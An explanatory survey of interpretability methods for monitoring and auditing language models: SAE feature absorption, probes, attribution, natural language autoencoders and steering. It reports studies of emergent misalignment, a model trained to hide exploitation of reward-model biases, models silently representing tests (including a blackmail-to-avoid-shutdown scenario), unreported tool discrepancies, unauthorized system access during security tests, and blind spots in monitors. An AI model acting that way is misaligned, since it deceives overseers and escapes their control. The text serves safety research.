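A feature can look like a good detector and still miss a whole class of cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced such gaps to concepts that form a hierarchy. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short" would need both to fire on that word. Training can avoid this as follows:

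1. The decoder direction of the "short" feature tilts until it includes the "starts with S" direction.
2. The "short" feature now supplies both parts of the activation, so the "starts with S" feature no longer needs to fire on this word.
3. The encoder learns to keep the "starts with S" feature silent there.
4. The reconstruction is as good as before with one fewer active feature, which lowers the penalty on total strength. In a TopK SAE, another feature can use the free slot to reduce the squared error.

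The general feature still fires on most other words with S as the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 steps taken by an AI agent. In 200 of those steps, the agent deletes data without permission, and 60 of those 200 delete database tables. The dictionary has a general feature for unauthorized deletion and a specific one for deleting tables. The two concepts have directions at right angles, and each concept has strength 1 when present.

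| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Steps where the general feature fires | 200 | 140 |
| Steps where the table feature fires | 60, at strength 1 | 60, at strength 1.41 |
| Total strength | 260 | 225 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the general feature | 100% | 70% |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who reads the steps where the general feature fires will see only correct detections. Testing the feature's description may not reveal that it misses table deletions, because a random sample of other steps would contain few of them. If the agent moves to a job where 160 of 200 unauthorized deletions involve tables, recall falls to 20%. An alarm that triggers when either feature fires would catch all 200, but only if someone knows to include the table feature.

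Absorption also changes the ranking by reconstruction. The general feature's summed squared strength falls from 200 to 140, while the table feature's doubles from 60 to 120.

Chanin and colleagues produced the effect in a simulation with four concepts and four SAE features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then changed the simulation so that one concept, present 5% of the time, occurred only alongside another, present 25% of the time. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of that concept's occurrences.

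The same pattern appeared in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature detected tokens starting with S (F1 score 0.81) but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

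Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature. The model was therefore using first-letter information from a feature that seemed to be about a single word.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. None of the SAEs detected first letters as well as a probe. Those with few active features per token tended to miss more cases, and those with many tended to raise more false alarms.

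### SAE features against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE features with probes on the original activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activation on the last token of each text.

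Their baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. To test whether adding SAE probes to the baselines helped, they chose the method with the best validation AUC for each task and recorded its test AUC. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

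SAE probes didn't help in harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues tried as few as two training examples, classes that made up as little as 5% of the data, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. They also tested eight tasks on altered data, such as translated text, where SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

The result depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, the figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text while the baselines still saw only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also learn which tokens to use.

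A 2024 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported a more favorable result: features had advantages over raw activations in a few scenarios for detecting bioweapons-related text, though raw activations were a strong baseline. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, that baseline used the highest value of each activation coordinate across all tokens, a method that worked poorly in their own tests. This may explain why features did better in the 2024 post.

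Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results arose because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They also cite a study of 500 concepts in which four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAE features did.

In a 2025 test closer to safety work, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to work well on new data because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns than a probe on the whole activation.

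The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests, and these requests still counted as harmful even if the model complied. They also turned harmful-looking texts into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in them. The new data came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

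An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features did worse, even after the team fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data. Probes on five or more features closed most of the gap and were nearly perfect on familiar data, but they lost more accuracy on the new data than the ordinary probe did. The team had predicted the opposite. Because of this result and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

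Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions. It scored 0.0018 below the ordinary probe on familiar test data, but 0.048 below it on the new data. Testing only on familiar data can therefore make a reconstruction seem to contain everything a monitor needs when it doesn't.

SAE features did help the team clean the data. One of the best features for separating the two training sets responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. The team removed differences like this, which probably improved the ordinary probe on new data too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar flaws in other datasets, but they could also find them by looking at the text that most activated an ordinary probe.

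Researchers still use probes for newer problems, such as reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking while the model is running.

### What ablation inside a monitor tests

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor for AI agents that use tools such as search engines and email. Just before each action, the monitor averages the model's activations over the last 32 tokens, splits them into SAE features and uses a linear probe to predict whether the step requires a tool. A separate probe predicts how risky the tool call will be.

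The top-ranked features were set to zero and the probe was run again to find out which ones mattered. In GPT-OSS 20B, zeroing ten features flipped the probe's prediction on 4 of 10 steps. In Gemma 3 27B, zeroing 200 features flipped it on only 1 of 10 steps.

These ablations change only the monitor. If p is the predicted probability that the step needs a tool, the probe computes

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

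where w_i is the weight the probe gives feature i, and b is a constant. Setting z_i to zero therefore lowers the left-hand side by exactly w_i z_i. If the weight is 0.5, the strength is 4 and the left-hand side starts at 1, it falls to −1, and p drops from 0.73 to 0.27. The language model plays no part in this calculation, so the result would be the same if the model never used the feature. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave the causal test for future work. That test would edit the activation, let the model continue and record whether it still calls the tool.

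Their monitor also shows that a signal can be useful when the model fails to act on it. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, and the monitor flagged about three quarters of these failures. In the main test, the monitor caught a similar share of all steps that needed a tool.

A probe on the raw activations was more accurate on held-out data of the same kind. These are the results for GPT-OSS, from slightly different sets of about 2,000 steps:

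| Probe | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 74% | 23% |
| Raw activations | 82% | 18% |

On a different benchmark, the SAE probe was correct more often for GPT-OSS (87.6%, compared with 84.7%) but less often for Gemma (77.7%, compared with 81.9%). Tatsat and Shater still prefer SAE features because a reviewer can see which ones led to an alarm.

### Does a causal link help on new data?

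A feature can be a good detector without affecting the output, but one that does affect it might be more reliable when the data change. The question-mark feature separated harmful from harmless training examples, but it probably had little to do with whether the model would refuse. Researchers could have used an ablation test to reject it before it failed on harmful questions. A feature that the model uses to recognize harm should depend less on coincidences in the training data.

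A causal test shows what happens when a feature fires, but not whether it will fire on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Ablating the feature on English text would not have exposed this problem.

They also tested how much irrelevant features contributed to failures on new data. For three tasks, they had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on altered data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. They concluded that the third task needed all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by changing the data, so removing irrelevant features, whether by description or by ablation,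 would probably have fixed only a small part of the problem.

A feature's causal effect can also change more than its firing does. For example, ablating Munigety's name features had much less effect on the reworded prompts, but the features would still have been useful to a monitor there.

The DeepMind result counts against the claim only indirectly, because the team chose features by how well they separated the training examples and didn't test the features' effects. Sam Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe in such a test. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. In the same discussion, another researcher reported that linear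 probes classified well even though they mostly fitted accidental patterns, and that steering or ablating along the probes' directions didn't work.

A direct test would compare features that detect a behavior equally well on familiar data but differ in their ablation effects, and check which ones still detect it on new data. Until such a test supports the claim, ablation effect is at most a tiebreaker between detectors that do equally well on held-out data.

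### Single neurons as detectors

Trained probes need labeled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of misbehavior. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's own neurons could be used instead. They studied open-weight models and used no SAE or labels. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and what each neuron adds to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

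This is a good result for a method that needs no extra training, although one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. That is encouraging for interpreting what a neuron adds in a given context, but a monitor that relies on the neuron can still raise false alarms if the neuron fires in unrelated contexts.

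Using several kinds of evidence to choose neurons is sensible, because descriptions alone can be wrong. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, one SAE feature detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it. (Translating whole activations into text, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, is another option that needs no labels.)

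### A rule for choosing a detector

When labeled examples exist, researchers should rank candidate features by recall on held-out data at a fixed false-alarm rate:

1. Decide how many false alarms reviewers can handle, and use harmless text to set each candidate's threshold accordingly.
2. Measure recall at that threshold on data from other sources, with different wording and, if relevant, in other languages. A random split of one dataset would leave the same accidental patterns in both halves.
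3. Fit one probe to the original activations and another to the SAE's reconstructions, and test both on the same held-out data.

If the activation probe works but the reconstruction probe fails, the dictionary has lost the information or made it hard to read, and choosing different features is unlikely to help. If both probes work but each individual feature misses many cases, the information is probably spread over several features, possibly because of absorption. A small set of features or the activation probe may then be a better monitor. If neither probe works, the layer may not represent the property, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

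A dictionary's overall reconstruction score can't replace this check, because the property may account for very little of the variance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found no significant improvement in detection from newer ones.

Confirming a very low false-alarm rate requires a lot of harmless text. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent harmless examples, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 examples with no false alarms. The altered datasets in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues had 300 examples each, which is enough to reveal a large drop in AUC but too few to set a threshold for such low rates. Researchers also need a final test set that they did not use to choose the feature, because the best of 131,000 features on one set of examples often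 owes some of its success to chance.

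## Choosing features to find what caused a behavior

A monitor can use any feature that fires at the right times, but someone tracing a behavior to its source needs a feature that helped produce it. If researchers already have a bad answer to explain, they can rank features by their effect on that answer. They can't do this when checking a new model for problems that nobody has identified, because they have no output to measure.

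### Features that became more active after bad training

OpenAI has spent the most effort on the first kind of case, using emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it malicious in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice on one subject, such as health or car maintenance. They then asked each model 44 test questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while most of the models fine-tuned on incorrect advice gave them about 60% of the time.

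To find the cause, they compared the models before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on the test questions and record the average strength of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features.
2. Rank the features by how much their average strength rose.
3. Steer with each of the top 1,000. For the most promising, use the highest strength that keeps incoherent answers to at most 10%.
4. Read the texts that activate the features with the largest effects.

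Six of the ten features with the largest effects were:

| Feature | Rank by rise in strength | Misaligned answers when turned up in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 23% |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 15% |
| First-person narrative | 573 | 6% |

The toxic persona feature fires most strongly on the speech of morally questionable characters. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misaligned answers.

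The rise in strength produced a useful shortlist but a poor final ranking. None of the nine features that rose more than the toxic persona made the final ten. Testing only the top 100 would have found the four strongest of those ten and missed the other six. The method also can't find features that mattered but hardly changed in strength, because they never reach the steering stage.

No single feature reproduced everything the fine-tuned models did. On a test of factual accuracy, eight models fine-tuned on incorrect advice gave wrong answers 61–92% of the time. Turning up the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o produced no wrong answers, and turning up the sarcasm and satire feature produced them 22% of the time. It is therefore fair to say that the toxic persona caused the malicious answers, but not that it caused the false ones.

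### Ranking by attribution

Ranking by change in strength requires an earlier version of the model for comparison, and the features that changed most may not be the ones that caused the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore replaced this step with attribution, which needs only one model and some prompts on which it sometimes misbehaves. For each prompt, they sampled one bad answer and one acceptable answer, estimated how much each feature had raised the probability of each answer, and took the difference.

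The subtraction removes the part of a feature's effect that is the same for both answers. Suppose a user asks about a headache, and the model sometimes gives dangerous advice. A feature for medical topics might raise the log-probability of both the dangerous and the safe answer by 0.9, so its score is zero. A feature that raises the dangerous answer by 0.5 and the safe one by 0.1 scores 0.4, even though it contributed less to each answer.

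They tried this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They sampled 35 pairs of answers from the first and 148 from the second. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by change in strength, and GPT-5 graded the results. The attribution list contained more features that could steer the behavior in either direction, and their average effect was larger.

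The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. Turning up this feature in a separate, well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than turning up any other feature on either list did.

This is good evidence for using attribution, but the two lists differed in more than the ranking method. The attribution list came from pairs of answers by one model, and the other list came from comparing two models. A cleaner test would also rank features by how much more active they are in the bad answers than in the acceptable ones.

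Steering is also an imperfect test of what caused the original answers, because it shows only that a feature *can* produce or suppress the behavior. To confirm that a feature led to a particular answer, researchers could ablate it on that prompt and check whether the answer becomes less likely.

### A top feature with a harmless label

Someone searching a list of feature descriptions for malice or flattery would probably have missed the feature that ranked first by attribution. GPT-5 summarized the web passages that activated it most as "long-form political argumentation" on topics such as civic policy and ideological conflict.

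Evidence about the feature's effects was more revealing. Its decoder direction favored tokens including "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", and GPT-5 described the text produced by steering with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore named it the "provocative" feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' distinction between describing a feature's inputs and describing its effects matters here because only the effects connect this feature to the behavior.

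Wang and colleagues found that many persona features stay active over long stretches of a document, on tokens with no obvious connection to the concept. This makes the features harder to label, because a reader who looks only at the highlighted words may see no pattern.

Clarity still matters after attribution has identified a feature. The attribution scores showed that both failures involved the same feature, but only the steered text suggested what the failures might have in common, a tendency toward over-the-top content.

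### Features that became less active

A behavior can also result from the loss of something that used to prevent it. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports steering experiments with the 1,000 features that weakened most after training on bad advice.

The feature that had weakened most was also the best at reducing misalignment. Turning it back up cut misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and incoherent answers also stayed below 1%. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. In web text, the most effective feature responds to instructions and explanations. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is partly why it is called the "assistant persona" feature. Several of the other helpful features concern answering questions or giving advice.

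Turning these features down in the original model rarely made it misaligned, whereas the toxic persona feature could both cause and suppress misalignment. OpenAI describes the toxic and sarcastic personas as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. An ablation study of the original model would probably rank the protective features low, even though restoring one can fix the fine-tuned model.

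Attribution can identify a feature's absence as a cause of a behavior, but only if the feature is active in the baseline. Suppose a protective feature has an average strength of 2 but is inactive on some prompt, and each unit of strength would lower the log-probability of the bad answer by 0.3. With a baseline of zero, the feature's score is 0 because its strength already equals the baseline. With its average strength as the baseline, attribution shows that the feature's absence raised the log-probability of the bad answer by 0.6.

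Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a feature's average strength over many prompts as the baseline, so their method can in principle find features whose absence caused a behavior. However, a feature that rarely fires has an average close to zero, so the method would give its absence almost no credit. If an earlier version of the model is available, the feature's strength on the same prompt in that version is a better baseline.

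### Searching without a known bad answer

The methods so far depend on examples of the behavior. Wang and colleagues tested how much of their search would work without such examples by dropping the 44 test questions and ranking features by how much more active they became on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still in the top 100, so someone reading 100 descriptions might have noticed them. But the next step, steering, still required a behavior to grade, and the search required a model from before the fine-tuning.

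Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, need neither. An NLA has no dictionary of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer, V, takes an activation x and writes a description t of fewer than 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

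$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - R(t)\|^2, \qquad t \sim V(x)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Because descriptions have limited space, the reward favors the statements that most reduce the error. This is much like keeping the features with the highest reconstruction contribution, except that the verbalizer can write new statements instead of choosing from a fixed set.

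Reconstruction alone doesn't make the descriptions readable. In early runs, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. After training on the summaries, the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced these figures only slightly, so the descriptions probably didn't carry the information in a hidden code.

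### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Companies test how their models behave in dangerous situations, but the results may be misleading if a model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual. Some models write that the situation may be a test, but others might represent it as one without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

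Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such statements more widely. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They counted 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

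A transcript is counted if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so occasional errors add up. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 4.9% of transcripts would be counted. Such errors are unlikely to explain the 16% and 26%, because the rate in real conversations is low, though text that looks like a test might prompt more mistakes.

Two experiments support the results. Steering the model toward or away from representing its situation as a test raised or lowered the rate in all six evaluations tried. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

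The rates are more useful for comparisons than for estimating how often a model recognizes a test. In the blackmail simulation, the NLA rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

### From a description to a cause

NLAs have also helped trace behaviors to their origins. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. It still did so when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and they suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English.

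This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Attribution might also have found a Russian feature active early in the message, since there was a Russian answer to trace back from. But the descriptions added a detail about the user that pointed toward the faulty data.

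In another case, the researchers used attribution to check an NLA's descriptions. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Using attribution on SAE features, the researchers found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had influenced the reply more than one for numbers ending in 92.

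Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. The result suggests that the description captured something the model was using, although the original behavior was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

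### A test of auditing

The clearest test of open-ended search used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal doing so.

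An AI agent then investigated the model. The agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases; finding individual odd habits was not enough. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

SAEs didn't reliably help. The agents found SAE features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The SAE and the NLA were both trained only on general text, so the SAE may never have learned such a feature. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned about the invented study.

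The result has other limits. Agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, and they didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. Text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but probably favored the NLA.

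### False statements

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, another description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text remained common throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative.

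Broad themes were right more often than specific details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

They also tested whether reconstruction could separate true claims from false ones by deleting one claim at a time and measuring the rise in error, which is that claim's reconstruction contribution. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. False claims related to the text also contributed more than unrelated ones, presumably because even a wrong detail about Korean history gives the reconstructor the correct subject.

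Anyone can check the verbalizer's quotations against the prompt, but there is no similar record for checking its claims about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Its accuracy on checkable claims is only indirect evidence of whether its claims about reasoning are accurate.

### How much reconstruction explains

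NLAs are the strongest case for using reconstruction to look for unknown problems. Researchers didn't have to specify test awareness, language switching or reward-model bias during training, and all three appeared in the NLA's descriptions. An attribution study would have needed an output to explain, and a model's outputs may look fine even when it internally represents the possibility that it is being tested.

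But this doesn't show that ranking SAE features by reconstruction contribution would work equally well. The SAE in the auditing test was also trained to reconstruct activations, and it failed. A dictionary of limited size has to leave out rare concepts, while an NLA can describe them in ordinary words. NLA training also rescales every activation to length one, so a few very long activations can't dominate the error. Some of the NLA's ability came from the model it copied and the summaries it first learned from. On one classification test, reinforcement learning improved the Opus 4.6 NLA only from 83% to 86%.

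Gradients can also support an open-ended search. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and reports that it reveals reasoning missing from the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that this "Jacobian lens" averages matrices of derivatives over many token positions. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results, which made it better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Like an NLA, the Jacobian lens can be applied without choosing a behavior in advance, so reconstruction isn't the only approach that avoids that choice.

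### How Anthropic uses these tools

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was giving more priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, which Lindsey notes often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context drove the decision. Anthropic had already used NLAs in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to use them in future audits to check for unspoken awareness of being tested.

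Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases that call for investigating what caused a model's behavior. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. To judge these cases, investigators need to know whether the model represented its target as real, and its written reasoning may not be enough to tell.

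The search for further incidents also shows why compute matters. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. Using an NLA to describe one activation from each of the 481 million, at about 500 tokens per description, would have meant writing roughly 240 billion tokens. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describing every token is practical for only around 10,000 tokens of a single transcript. Investigators therefore need to find suspicious passages with a less compute-intensive method before using an NLA to study them.

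## Choosing features to steer or remove a behavior

Changing a feature is a good way to control a behavior only if the change affects the behavior strongly, leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact, and keeps working on untested prompts. A feature that helped cause the behavior may not meet these conditions.

### Measuring control and its costs

Researchers measure a feature's effect on a behavior by how much the behavior's frequency changes at a given steering strength, or by the smallest steering strength that produces a given change. They also need to measure the damage that strong steering does. Common checks are a judge's rating of fluency, the amount of repetition, the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text, and accuracy on unrelated tasks.

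Features should be compared at strengths that produce the same effect, rather than at the same strength. Suppose feature A at strength 2 and feature B at strength 8 both reduce the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 5%. If A lowers accuracy on a math test by six percentage points and B lowers it by one, B is the better choice even though it needs a higher strength.

Checking whether a feature's effect is stable requires measuring it separately on each kind of prompt. Suppose intervening on feature A raises the refusal rate by 20 points on each of five kinds of harmful request, while intervening on feature B raises it by 50 points on three kinds and lowers it by 25 on the other two. Both interventions raise the rate by 20 points on average, but the one on B makes the model more dangerous on two kinds of request.

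### The AxBench verdict

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, combined the intended effect and two kinds of damage in one score. They steered Gemma 2 chat models toward 500 concepts at each of four layers while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

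$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A feature therefore scores 0 if it makes the model write fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of the question.

For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best one on five instructions and tested it on five others. These are the average scores for Gemma-2-9B:

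| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.186 | 0.143 |
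| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were "not competitive". Simply telling the model to include the concept worked best.

The results also show that detecting a concept well has little to do with steering it well. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in labeled examples raised the average detection AUC across the four layers from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes had an AUC of 0.94 but steered worse than the SAE features chosen either way.

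Larger pushes always made the models worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, they eventually made the concept less visible too.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor result for SAEs came partly from their labels, which were automated descriptions of the text that activates each feature. If a feature activates on one concept but promotes another, the judge looks for the wrong concept and gives a low score even when the effect is strong.

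### Input and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed two scores to separate what a feature responds to from what it promotes. Both start from the 20 tokens that score highest when the feature's decoder direction is projected directly onto the vocabulary.

The input score is based on up to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature. From each text, it takes the token that activates the feature most. The score is the share of these tokens that appear among those 20 tokens.

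The output score needs only the short prompt "In my experience," and a large increase in the feature's strength. Of the 20 tokens, take the one the model ranks highest, and let r be its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The score is the change in a rank-weighted probability:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p$$

Any token with a substantial probability ranks near the top of a vocabulary of many thousands, so weighting by rank barely changes the output score. For example, if turning up the feature raises the best token's probability from 0.001 to 0.6, the score is about 0.6.

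In random samples of 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse pattern, and those in between had low scores on both.

One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write coherent sentences that mentioned hair. The few features that scored high on both often behaved like the "primary" feature. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

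Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features above a minimum output score:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The abstract's "2–3x" improvement is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores, which were also unfiltered but much lower than the unfiltered scores in this table. At layer 31, AxBench's score was 0.140 and the unfiltered score here was 0.387, a difference three times as large as the gain from filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that the two sets of unfiltered scores differ because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

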